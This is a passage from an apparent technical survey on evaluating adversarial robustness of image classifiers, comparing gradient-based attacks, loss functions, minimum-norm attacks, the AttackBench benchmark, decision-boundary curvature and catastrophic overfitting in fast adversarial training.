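Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum, on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on slightly more with other losses. It did worse mainly on defences that masked their gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was modest. With cross-entropy, the networks' average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD.

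### Three losses

Changing the loss made a larger difference. PGD needs some quantity to climb, and the obvious candidate is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all classes k.

The margin loss is simply the negative of the margin:

margin loss = max z_k − z_y = −M(x), with the maximum over all k other than y.

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas no fixed value of the cross-entropy separates right answers from wrong ones when there are more than two classes. Croce and Hein proposed a third option, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Writing z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits,

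DLR = −M(x) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes none of the classifier's answers, so it shouldn't change the result of an attack. If each logit z_k becomes cz_k + b, the constant b cancels from both the numerator and the denominator of the DLR loss. Both are then c times as large as before, and their ratio is unchanged. Here is what happens to the three losses when the true class has the first logit and all logits grow tenfold:

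| Loss | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (50, 30, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −2/4 = −0.5 | −20/40 = −0.5 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks along with the loss, and rounding can turn it into exactly zero. The margin loss changes too, but its gradient only becomes ten times longer, so an attack that uses the sign of this gradient takes the same steps as before.

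The denominator of the DLR loss also steers the search towards points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. A targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target class t had the third-largest logit, the loss −(z_y − z_t)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) would equal −1 for any correctly classified input, and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

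Over the same 43 networks, the most reliable version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss and 50.5% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the bound by more than four points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by less than one. The margin loss and DLR are nearly equal on average, but DLR fails less badly on individual networks, where the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For l2 budgets, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

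### When one term of the margin misdirects the search

The margin loss has two terms, and an attack can increase it by raising the highest wrong logit or by lowering the true one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when the gradients of these terms point in opposite directions and one is much stronger. In its one-dimensional example, the input is 0, the budget is 2 and the true class is 1. Both logits fall as the input moves to the right, but z₁ falls faster, so the margin loss z₂ − z₁ rises in that direction. The attack therefore goes to +2, where the classifier is still correct. On the left, z₂ eventually overtakes z₁, so −2 is an adversarial example, and an attack that only tried to raise z₂ would have found it.

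To measure the imbalance in an image, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term has the larger gradient. They sum the absolute gradient of the margin loss over each group, then divide the larger sum by the smaller to get the gradient imbalance ratio. A high ratio warns that an attack may overestimate robustness but doesn't measure by how much, because the imbalance can disappear after a few steps.

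They suspect label smoothing as a common cause. This training method asks the classifier to give some probability to every class instead of all of it to the true one. It pushes the wrong logits towards equality, and this tends to flatten their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Ma and colleagues' attack |
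|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appears to add almost six points to adversarial training when PGD is the only test, but it shows no benefit under the stronger attack.

The Margin Decomposition attack targets only one of the margin's two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then targets the full margin. It switches between the two terms from one restart to the next. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and gradually decreases. On a defence called adversarial interpolation, which uses label smoothing, accuracy was 73.1% under PGD and 45.1% under Margin Decomposition. On 1,000 images, PGD with 40 steps left accuracy at 72.5%, and 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered it only to 70.7%. Adding momentum made PGD slightly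 less effective, and the usual tests for gradient masking did not detect a problem.

Targeting each wrong class in turn works at least as well here. APGD with a targeted DLR loss cut the same defence's accuracy to 37.5%, as did a targeted version of Margin Decomposition. Across the 17 defences in the study, adding Margin Decomposition to a targeted attack gained at most 1.5 points. Targeting is not enough on its own, however, since PGD with a targeted margin loss and fixed steps of 0.8/255 left accuracy at 66.3%. This attack used a different loss and different step sizes from targeted APGD, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

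### Searching for the smallest change

All of these attacks need a budget set in advance, so a tester who wants robust accuracy at ten budgets has to run each one ten times. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One run over the test images gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this into a trade-off between size and success. For a target class t, their l2 attack minimises

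The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max( max z_k − z_t, 0 ), with the inner maximum over all k other than t. Here x is the original input, z_k is the logit for class k, t is the target class, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the perturbation.

The second term is positive until the target class has the highest logit and zero after that, so from then on the attack only reduces the size of δ. Replacing the 0 in f with a negative number makes the attack search for inputs that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. To keep pixels valid without clipping, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w instead.

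The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to perturbation size. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest one, found with the best value of c.

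The attack in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" minimizes the size of the perturbation plus c times f, a loss that falls as the image gets closer to being misclassified. The paper compared seven formulas for f. Cross-entropy did worst, and the best formula gave perturbations about a third as large. The cross-entropy gradient had a magnitude of about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary, where the attack then ignores the size of the perturbation. The logits change almost linearly between the two points, so a formula based on them can use one value of c throughout.

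The attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, which stops soon after it crosses the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 size was 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. But the finished attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, and the comparison of formulas used 200,000 steps per image (10,000 for each of 20 values of c). The attack suits a careful l2 test on a limited number of images, or a test that needs the network to make errors with high confidence.

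*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which avoids the constant c by running PGD inside a budget that keeps changing. Until the attack finds a misclassified point, it sets the budget to the size of the current perturbation plus |M| / ‖∇M‖_q, the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, it shrinks the budget by a small fraction whenever the current point is adversarial and enlarges it by the same fraction otherwise. If the fraction is 5%, a success at 0.40 leads to an attempt at 0.38, and a failure there leads to one at 0.399. The fraction and the step size decrease during the run, so the search settles near the boundary.

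This attack handles l1, l2 and l-infinity budgets, as well as l0, which counts how many inputs have changed, so it is a sensible first choice for plotting a full curve of robust accuracy against budget. It still depends on the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) and its successor *HO-FMN* (2024) use an automatic search to choose these settings.

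### Attacks that follow the boundary

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which builds on DeepFool. DeepFool projects only the current point onto each linearised boundary, so the point can move further from the original image with each step. FAB also projects the original image onto the same boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, with a slight overshoot. Both projections keep pixel values within the allowed range, whereas DeepFool ignores this range when projecting and clips afterwards.

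When the new point is adversarial, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there, so it keeps finding closer errors. A short final search along the line to the original image removes any remaining excess distance. The attack has no step size. Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the logits doesn't change its output, so it is useful for a classifier with unusually large or small logits.

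FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes. A targeted version avoids this by considering one wrong class at a time. FAB is also a poor choice for classifiers that use randomness, because it returns points almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. On one defence in Croce and Hein's later tests, the targeted version left accuracy at 79.3%, while a gradient-free attack cut it to 20.4%.

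*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts from an image the classifier already assigns to another class, such as a photograph of a cat when the original shows a dog. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step it computes the gradient of the margin, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and solves for the move that brings the point closest to the original while staying on the linearised boundary, within valid pixel values and within a maximum step length. The maximum step length is the main setting to tune.

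The boundary walk starts so far from the original image because gradients are most likely to be informative near the boundary. A classifier's gradients may be useless around correctly classified images, where PGD starts, but still useful where its prediction changes. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at a budget of 0.33, PGD reduced accuracy to 60.1% and the boundary walk reduced it to 49.1%. The walk's median l2 perturbation on that network was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Brendel and colleagues ran every attack five times per image with a range of settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these differences.

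This result counts against the conjecture that no gradient-based attack can do much better than PGD. Part of the gap may come from the loss, since PGD used cross-entropy and the boundary walk used the margin. The advantage also varies a lot between networks. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks left accuracies of 57.1% and 57.0%. The boundary walk is most useful as a second test of a classifier that PGD can't break, provided the tester can supply adversarial starting points.

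### AttackBench

Almost every paper that introduces an attack reports that the attack beats earlier ones, but the papers use different networks, budgets and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under common conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack could use 2,000 queries per image, counting every run of the network and every gradient computation, which allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. For attacks that need a fixed budget, the benchmark added a search for the smallest budget at which they succeed. It also recorded the best adversarial example from the whole run, whereas many attack libraries return only the last point.

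The benchmark's score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best known result. For every image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found, and uses these to draw the lowest available curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let ρ be the network's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero, A the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the lowest curve. Then

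optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

If ρε₀ is 0.9, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.45, the score is (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. Because the score is relative to the other attacks, one that matches the best result on every image scores 100% even if they all miss the same adversarial examples.

Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, the two best attacks for each norm were:

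| Norm | Best attack | Optimality | Runtime (s) | Second | Optimality | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 292 | Fast Minimum-Norm | 85.3% | 279 |
| l1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 280 | APGD | 90.9% | 892 |
| l2 | DDN | 92.9% | 278 | APGD | 92.9% | 709 |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | 626 | APGD | 97.5% | 712 |

DDN is an l2 attack that adjusts its budget as it runs, and Fast Minimum-Norm extends this idea to other norms. PDPGD optimises the size limit alongside the perturbation, and σ-zero is a specialised l0 attack. Members of the AttackBench team developed both DDN and σ-zero, though the benchmark's code is public. FGSM scored 62.9% for l-infinity, even with a search over budgets.

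Nearly all the highest-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the length of the step. None of the winners uses a fixed step size, and few of them use momentum or more elaborate optimisers.

The ranking applies to attacks as their libraries supply them, with default settings, and is less reliable as a judgement on the underlying algorithms. Cinà and colleagues had to cut the Carlini–Wagner attack below its usual 10,000 steps for each value of c to fit the common limit. Brendel and colleagues' boundary walk came last for l-infinity, succeeding on only 42.9% of images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, changing the image into one of another class always counts as a success, so this result suggests a problem with the starting points or the code. The original implementation also crashes if any image in a batch lacks an adversarial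 starting point.

Different implementations of the same attack could also give very different results. For l1 budgets on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. ART uses five random starts by default where the original uses one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. With unlimited queries, the extra starts would probably have helped. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% for l-infinity and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original ran with the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses DLR by default.

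Other discrepancies were inefficiencies or bugs. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute two gradients where one would do, so they complete fewer steps within the query limit. One library's version of DeepFool crashes on certain class labels. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an attack's implementation before relying on it. Anyone publishing a robustness figure should at least report the library, loss, step size and number of steps and restarts, because "APGD" alone could refer to an attack that scores 97% or one that scores 39%.

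## How curved decision boundaries defeat linear steps

An attack can fail even with good settings and bug-free code, because the gradient gives only a linear approximation around the current point. If the decision boundary curves, its nearest point may lie in a direction that this approximation does not indicate. The attack can then end at a correctly classified point even though an adversarial example exists well within the perturbation budget.

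### Curvature of the boundary and of the loss

Boundary curvature measures how quickly the decision boundary bends away from its tangent plane. Take a point z where two classes tie, and a direction v of length 1 that runs along the boundary there. Let H be the Hessian of the margin at z, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. The size of the curvature in direction v is

κ = |v · Hv| / ‖∇M(z)‖_2.

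Near z, a slice through the boundary in this direction looks like an arc of a circle with radius 1/κ, the radius of curvature. If inputs have d numbers, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at z, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions, which include those in which the boundary curves most strongly.

Many papers on attacks use "curvature" to mean the second derivatives of the loss or the logits, because these are easier to compute than the curvature of the decision boundary. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because they can disagree completely. A two-class classifier with margin 10x₁ has a flat boundary at x₁ = 0, but its cross-entropy loss has a second derivative of 25 there. Conversely, multiplying all logits by a large constant makes the cross-entropy almost flat around a confidently classified input without changing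 the boundary.

An attack on the margin depends on how well the linearisation predicts the margin at x + δ. If the margin is smooth, Taylor's theorem limits the error:

|M(x + δ) − M(x) − ∇M(x) · δ| ≤ (L/2) ‖δ‖_2²,

where L is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere between x and x + δ, or in other words the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. Halving the perturbation halves the predicted change but divides the error bound by four. PGD's short steps are therefore more accurate than FGSM's single long one. But short steps only make each local prediction accurate, and a sequence of accurate predictions can still lead away from the nearest error.

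### A parabola that hides its nearest point

Consider a classifier with two inputs and margin

g(x) = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂²,

which is positive where the classifier is right. At the origin the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so the linearisation is 1 − x₁. It predicts that the fastest way to an error is straight along the x₁ axis, and that the boundary is at distance 1. The boundary does cross the axis at (1, 0), so the prediction is exactly right in that direction.

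The nearest boundary point is somewhere else. Points on the boundary satisfy x₁ = 1 − 2x₂², so their squared distance from the origin is

(1 − 2x₂²)² + x₂² = 1 − 3x₂² + 4x₂⁴.

The distance is smallest when x₂² = 3/8, which gives the points (0.25, ±0.612) at a distance of √0.4375 ≈ 0.661. The linearisation predicts a margin of 0.75 at these points, but the true margin is 0. With L = 4, the Taylor bound on the error is 0.875.

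Now run PGD with an l2 budget of 0.8 and steps of length 0.1. The x₂ entry of the gradient is −4x₂, which is zero everywhere on the x₁ axis, so an attack that starts at the origin never leaves the axis. It reaches (0.8, 0) after eight steps and stays there with a margin of 0.2. This is a remarkably bad place to stop. Every nearby point on the edge of the budget has a lower margin, and 42% of the whole edge consists of adversarial examples, so a random guess on the edge would have been more useful. A slightly displaced start changes the outcome:

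| Start | Steps | End point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 or more | (0.80, 0) | 0.20 |
| (0, 0.01) | 8 | (0.78, 0.14) | 0.18 |
| (0, 0.01) | 10 | (0.77, 0.20) | 0.14 |
| (0, 0.01) | 15 | (0.70, 0.39) | −0.005 |

The small displacement gives the gradient a small sideways component, which grows by about 40% per step at first. The attack then slides along the edge of the budget until it crosses the boundary. It would have failed with only ten steps, and a start ten times closer to the axis needs roughly ten more. In a real network the sideways gradient is rarely exactly zero, so I expect this failure to show up more often as slow progress than as no progress.

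DeepFool also goes wrong here. From the origin it jumps to (1, 0), applies its final push and returns a perturbation of length 1.02, 54% longer than necessary. A method that only uses gradients can't detect the error at that point. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) note in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, but the perturbation to (1, 0) does that too.

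According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), where a boundary bends towards the input, a point on it can be the nearest only if the radius of curvature there exceeds the point's distance from the input. At (1, 0) the curvature is 4, so the radius is 0.25. The distance is 1, so (1, 0) cannot be the nearest point. At the true nearest points, the radius is about 4.6, which exceeds the distance of 0.661.

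*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses second derivatives to derive lower and upper limits on the minimum distortion for a loss that is quadratic near the input. The lower limit comes from the worst case, in which the steepest slope and the strongest curvature act in the same direction. In the parabola example, a perturbation of length r would then lower the margin by r + 2r², which reaches the full margin of 1 at r = 0.5, so no shorter perturbation can succeed. Moving only in the most curved direction, x₂, gives the upper limit, because the margin falls by 2r² and reaches zero at r = 0.707. The true minimum of 0.661 lies between these limits, and the linear estimate of 1 is above both.

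### Kinks in ReLU networks

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The logits are exactly linear within each region where the pattern of active units stays the same, so the Hessian is zero there and the boundary bends only between regions. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) describes the bend as the angle between the flat pieces in neighbouring regions. To measure curvature in such a network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the gradient at two points a finite distance apart, because exact second derivatives would miss the kinks.

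The gradient of a ReLU network is therefore perfect information about one region and no information about the next. Take a network with a single input and margin

M(x) = 1 − x + 2 max(0, x − 0.5) − 3 max(0, −x − 0.2).

Both ReLUs are off at x = 0, where the margin has a slope of −1, so the linearisation predicts an error at x = 1. But one ReLU switches on at x = 0.5, and the margin starts to rise again. With a budget of 0.9, FGSM ends at x = 0.9, where the margin is 0.9, while PGD with short steps gets stuck around x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.5. To the left of x = −0.2, the second ReLU makes the margin fall with a slope of 2, and the classifier is wrong below x = −0.8. An attack with short steps finds these errors only if it starts to the left of −0.2, which a uniformly random start does 39% of the time.

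*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways kinks mislead an attack. If a unit is just below zero and switching it on would help the attack, the gradient doesn't reflect this because the unit's derivative is zero, as with the second ReLU above. If a unit is just above zero and lowering it would help, the gradient can overstate the gain, which stops once the unit reaches zero. The paper's remedy deliberately makes the gradient less exact by passing some signal through the most promising blocked units and stopping it at some units that are about to switch off. On ImageNet, several existing attacks found smaller l2 perturbations with this change.

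Crossing many boundaries between linear regions need not hurt an attack, as Daniely and Schacham's theorem on random ReLU networks shows. The effect depends on how far the gradient turns in total. An attacker can also move between regions without using gradients. The smallest perturbation within one linear region is easy to find, so *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) searches region by region.

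### How curved are real boundaries?

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 classifiers around each of 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class. They trained a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each with and without adversarial examples. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that caused an error, then the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 perpendicular directions. To measure curvature, they used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so that second derivatives exist, and examined ten directions for each of 50 images.

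The boundary was close in many directions at once. This is the accuracy they report when each image moves a given l2 distance in the first or the tenth direction:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
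| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

The percentages are consistent with the share of images that survived multiplied by the network's ordinary test accuracy, so 1.91% would mean that 2 of the 100 images survived. At a distance of 0.25, the ordinary network misclassified nearly all images even in the tenth direction. In random directions between the 50 axes, the distance grew smoothly, which is evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated pockets. All these distances are upper bounds because they come from an attack.

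Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The boundary curved much more in the directions the attack had found than in random directions, and the difference between the two kinds of training was also clearer in the attack's directions. The boundary was more curved at points between an image and its adversarial version than at points between two test images. Checking local linearity in random directions can therefore miss much of the curvature that an attack encounters.

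How much curvature hinders an attack also depends on which way the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the input, as in the parabola, and negative where it bends away. Bending away barely hinders an attack, since the point straight ahead is still the nearest one locally. Every boundary point had curvature of both signs, but in ordinary networks the average tended to be negative. This may help explain why simple attacks find errors in these networks so easily, although the closeness of the boundary probably matters more.

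The study used one trained network per architecture and training method on CIFAR-10, and its curvature check on the larger architecture covered only ten images. Sun found similar results with a very different method, which uses only the classifier's predictions and fits circles to the boundary. On ImageNet, the average logarithm of the estimated curvature was between 3.2 and 3.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.2 and 2.4 for three robust ones.

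### What happens to the earlier measurements

Earlier work suggested that boundaries curve in only a few directions. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. Fawzi and colleagues found that in two trained CIFAR-10 networks, most of the boundary's principal curvatures near 1,000 images were close to zero, and the few strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. The 200 most curved shared directions captured 60% to 64% of the length of an adversarial perturbation, compared with 25% of the length of a random one. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) used curvature to explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on many images, which a flat model of the boundary could not fully explain.

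Paiton and colleagues argue that the formulas behind several measurements of boundary curvature are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, gave average errors of up to about 150,000 where the correct answer was 0.1. It projects the Hessian onto the boundary using a gradient that has not been scaled to length 1, and Fawzi and colleagues give the same projection in their paper. If their code followed the printed formula, the sizes of the curvatures they measured are unreliable.

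I think the criticism of the 2016 formula is much weaker. That formula does scale the gradient, and its average error on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions was 1/(nr) in all nine tests. The formula returns n numbers for a surface that has only n − 1 principal curvatures. The extra number, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, is zero, which would produce exactly this error. The other n − 1 numbers are correct. For an image with 3,072 input numbers, this makes no practical difference.

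The sign of the curvature also depends on each paper's convention. For the parabola at (1, 0), the formula of Fawzi and colleagues gives −4 if the correct class's logit comes first, while the convention of Paiton and colleagues gives +4. Both papers report a tendency towards negative curvature, so they may be describing opposite bends. Both also find that curvature concentrates in adversarial directions, which doesn't depend on the sign.

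### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also create the non-linearity that defeats an attack. Adversarial training with FGSM minimises a network's loss on FGSM's images. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its loss surface becomes so poorly approximated by a linear function that FGSM's images are harmless. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) called the second outcome a "degenerate" solution and showed that one-step attacks on such models produce images that even undefended models classify easily.

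Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the change can happen suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against a budget of 8/255 and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
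| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best FGSM version took 12 minutes to train and the PGD version took 69, which is a strong reason to want one-step training to work. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied.

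*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a collapse in robustness during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also reports gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the gradients are perpendicular. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

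Their experiments are evidence against the variety explanation. They changed PGD training so that every perturbation lay at a corner of the budget, as FGSM's do, and accuracy under attack stayed at 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. A random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, its typical l2 length falls to that of an FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Since the second-order error grows with the square of the length, this reduces the error by roughly a fifth. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% without random starts, almost the same as the 45.60% with them. Both figures come from training that stopped before any collapse.

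Random starts only postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, which was small enough to trace the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified slight noise. Small changes to the image then switched on nearly half of that filter's ReLUs, and the gradient changed direction. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify a responsible filter in deep networks, so the explanation is less certain there.

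GradAlign, a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) later reported that just adding noise to the images also works, and attributes this to better local linearity. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robustness on test images gradually declines during long adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) largely removed it by using activation functions with low curvature.

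*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan saved a network's weights every few batches and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. The direction of the training attack began to diverge from that of PGD 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, too briefly to show up in measurements made once per epoch. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so returning to the robust weights would barely have reduced the loss.

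To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops. With a suitable training loss, this prevented collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas half the runs without the reset collapsed. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a competing account, comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger in its input.

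A weak iterative attack can overestimate a model's robustness, just as FGSM can. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Three such steps from the original image can't use the full budget of 8/255, so this was a poor test anyway, but FGSM does use it and was similarly misleading. Evaluating any model trained on one-step attacks requires a much stronger attack than the one used in training.

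### Real robustness or easier attacks?

Adversarially trained classifiers are more robust than ordinary ones even though they are flatter and so have less of the curvature that defeats attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this when they gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network extra training on adversarial examples. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The network had become harder to fool, but FGSM was now nearly as effective as PGD.

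Flattening the parabolic boundary moves the nearest error further away and also makes the attack's estimate of the distance correct. If the margin is 1 − x₁ − ax₂², a larger a means a more curved boundary. The linear estimate of the distance is 1 for every a, but the true distance is 0.661 for a = 2, 0.866 for a = 1, and 1 when a is 1/2 or less.

This argument assumes a fixed gradient. Flatness alone gives no protection, since a linear classifier has no curvature and can still have a tiny minimum distortion. The argument therefore does not conflict with the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A robust classifier needs a small gradient relative to its margin, and low curvature keeps the gradient small everywhere within the perturbation budget.

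Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Their method, CURE, trains networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss and uses no adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, at least under that attack.

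Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, provide a better test because they used stronger attacks. Their regulariser penalises the largest linearisation error within the budget,

γ(x) = max |J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y) − ∇J(x, y) · δ|, with the maximum over all allowed δ,

as well as the size of the change that the gradient predicts at the worst point. The change in loss can't exceed the predicted change plus γ, so making both small for every allowed δ would guarantee a small change in loss. In practice, a few gradient steps only estimate the maximum, so the trained network comes with no such guarantee. When they measured γ during adversarial training, it was around 10 with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

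They then compared networks of the same architecture at a budget of 8/255. The weaker attack took 20 gradient-sign steps, and the strongest targeted every wrong class in turn using differences between logits:

| Training | Weaker attack | Strongest attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56.76% | 48.79% | 7.97 points |
| CURE | 48.56% | 45.43% | 3.13 points |
| Local linearity | 54.24% | 51.13% | 3.11 points |

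Adversarial training seemed 2.5 points better than local linearity under the weaker attack, but was 2.3 points worse under the strongest. Part of its apparent lead came from errors that the weaker attack missed. The flatter networks' robustness was mostly real, and weaker attacks measured it more accurately than they did for adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the local-linearity method trained five times faster than adversarial training and kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255.

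Very large logits can flatten the loss and make a classifier look more robust than it is. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by attacking the logits.

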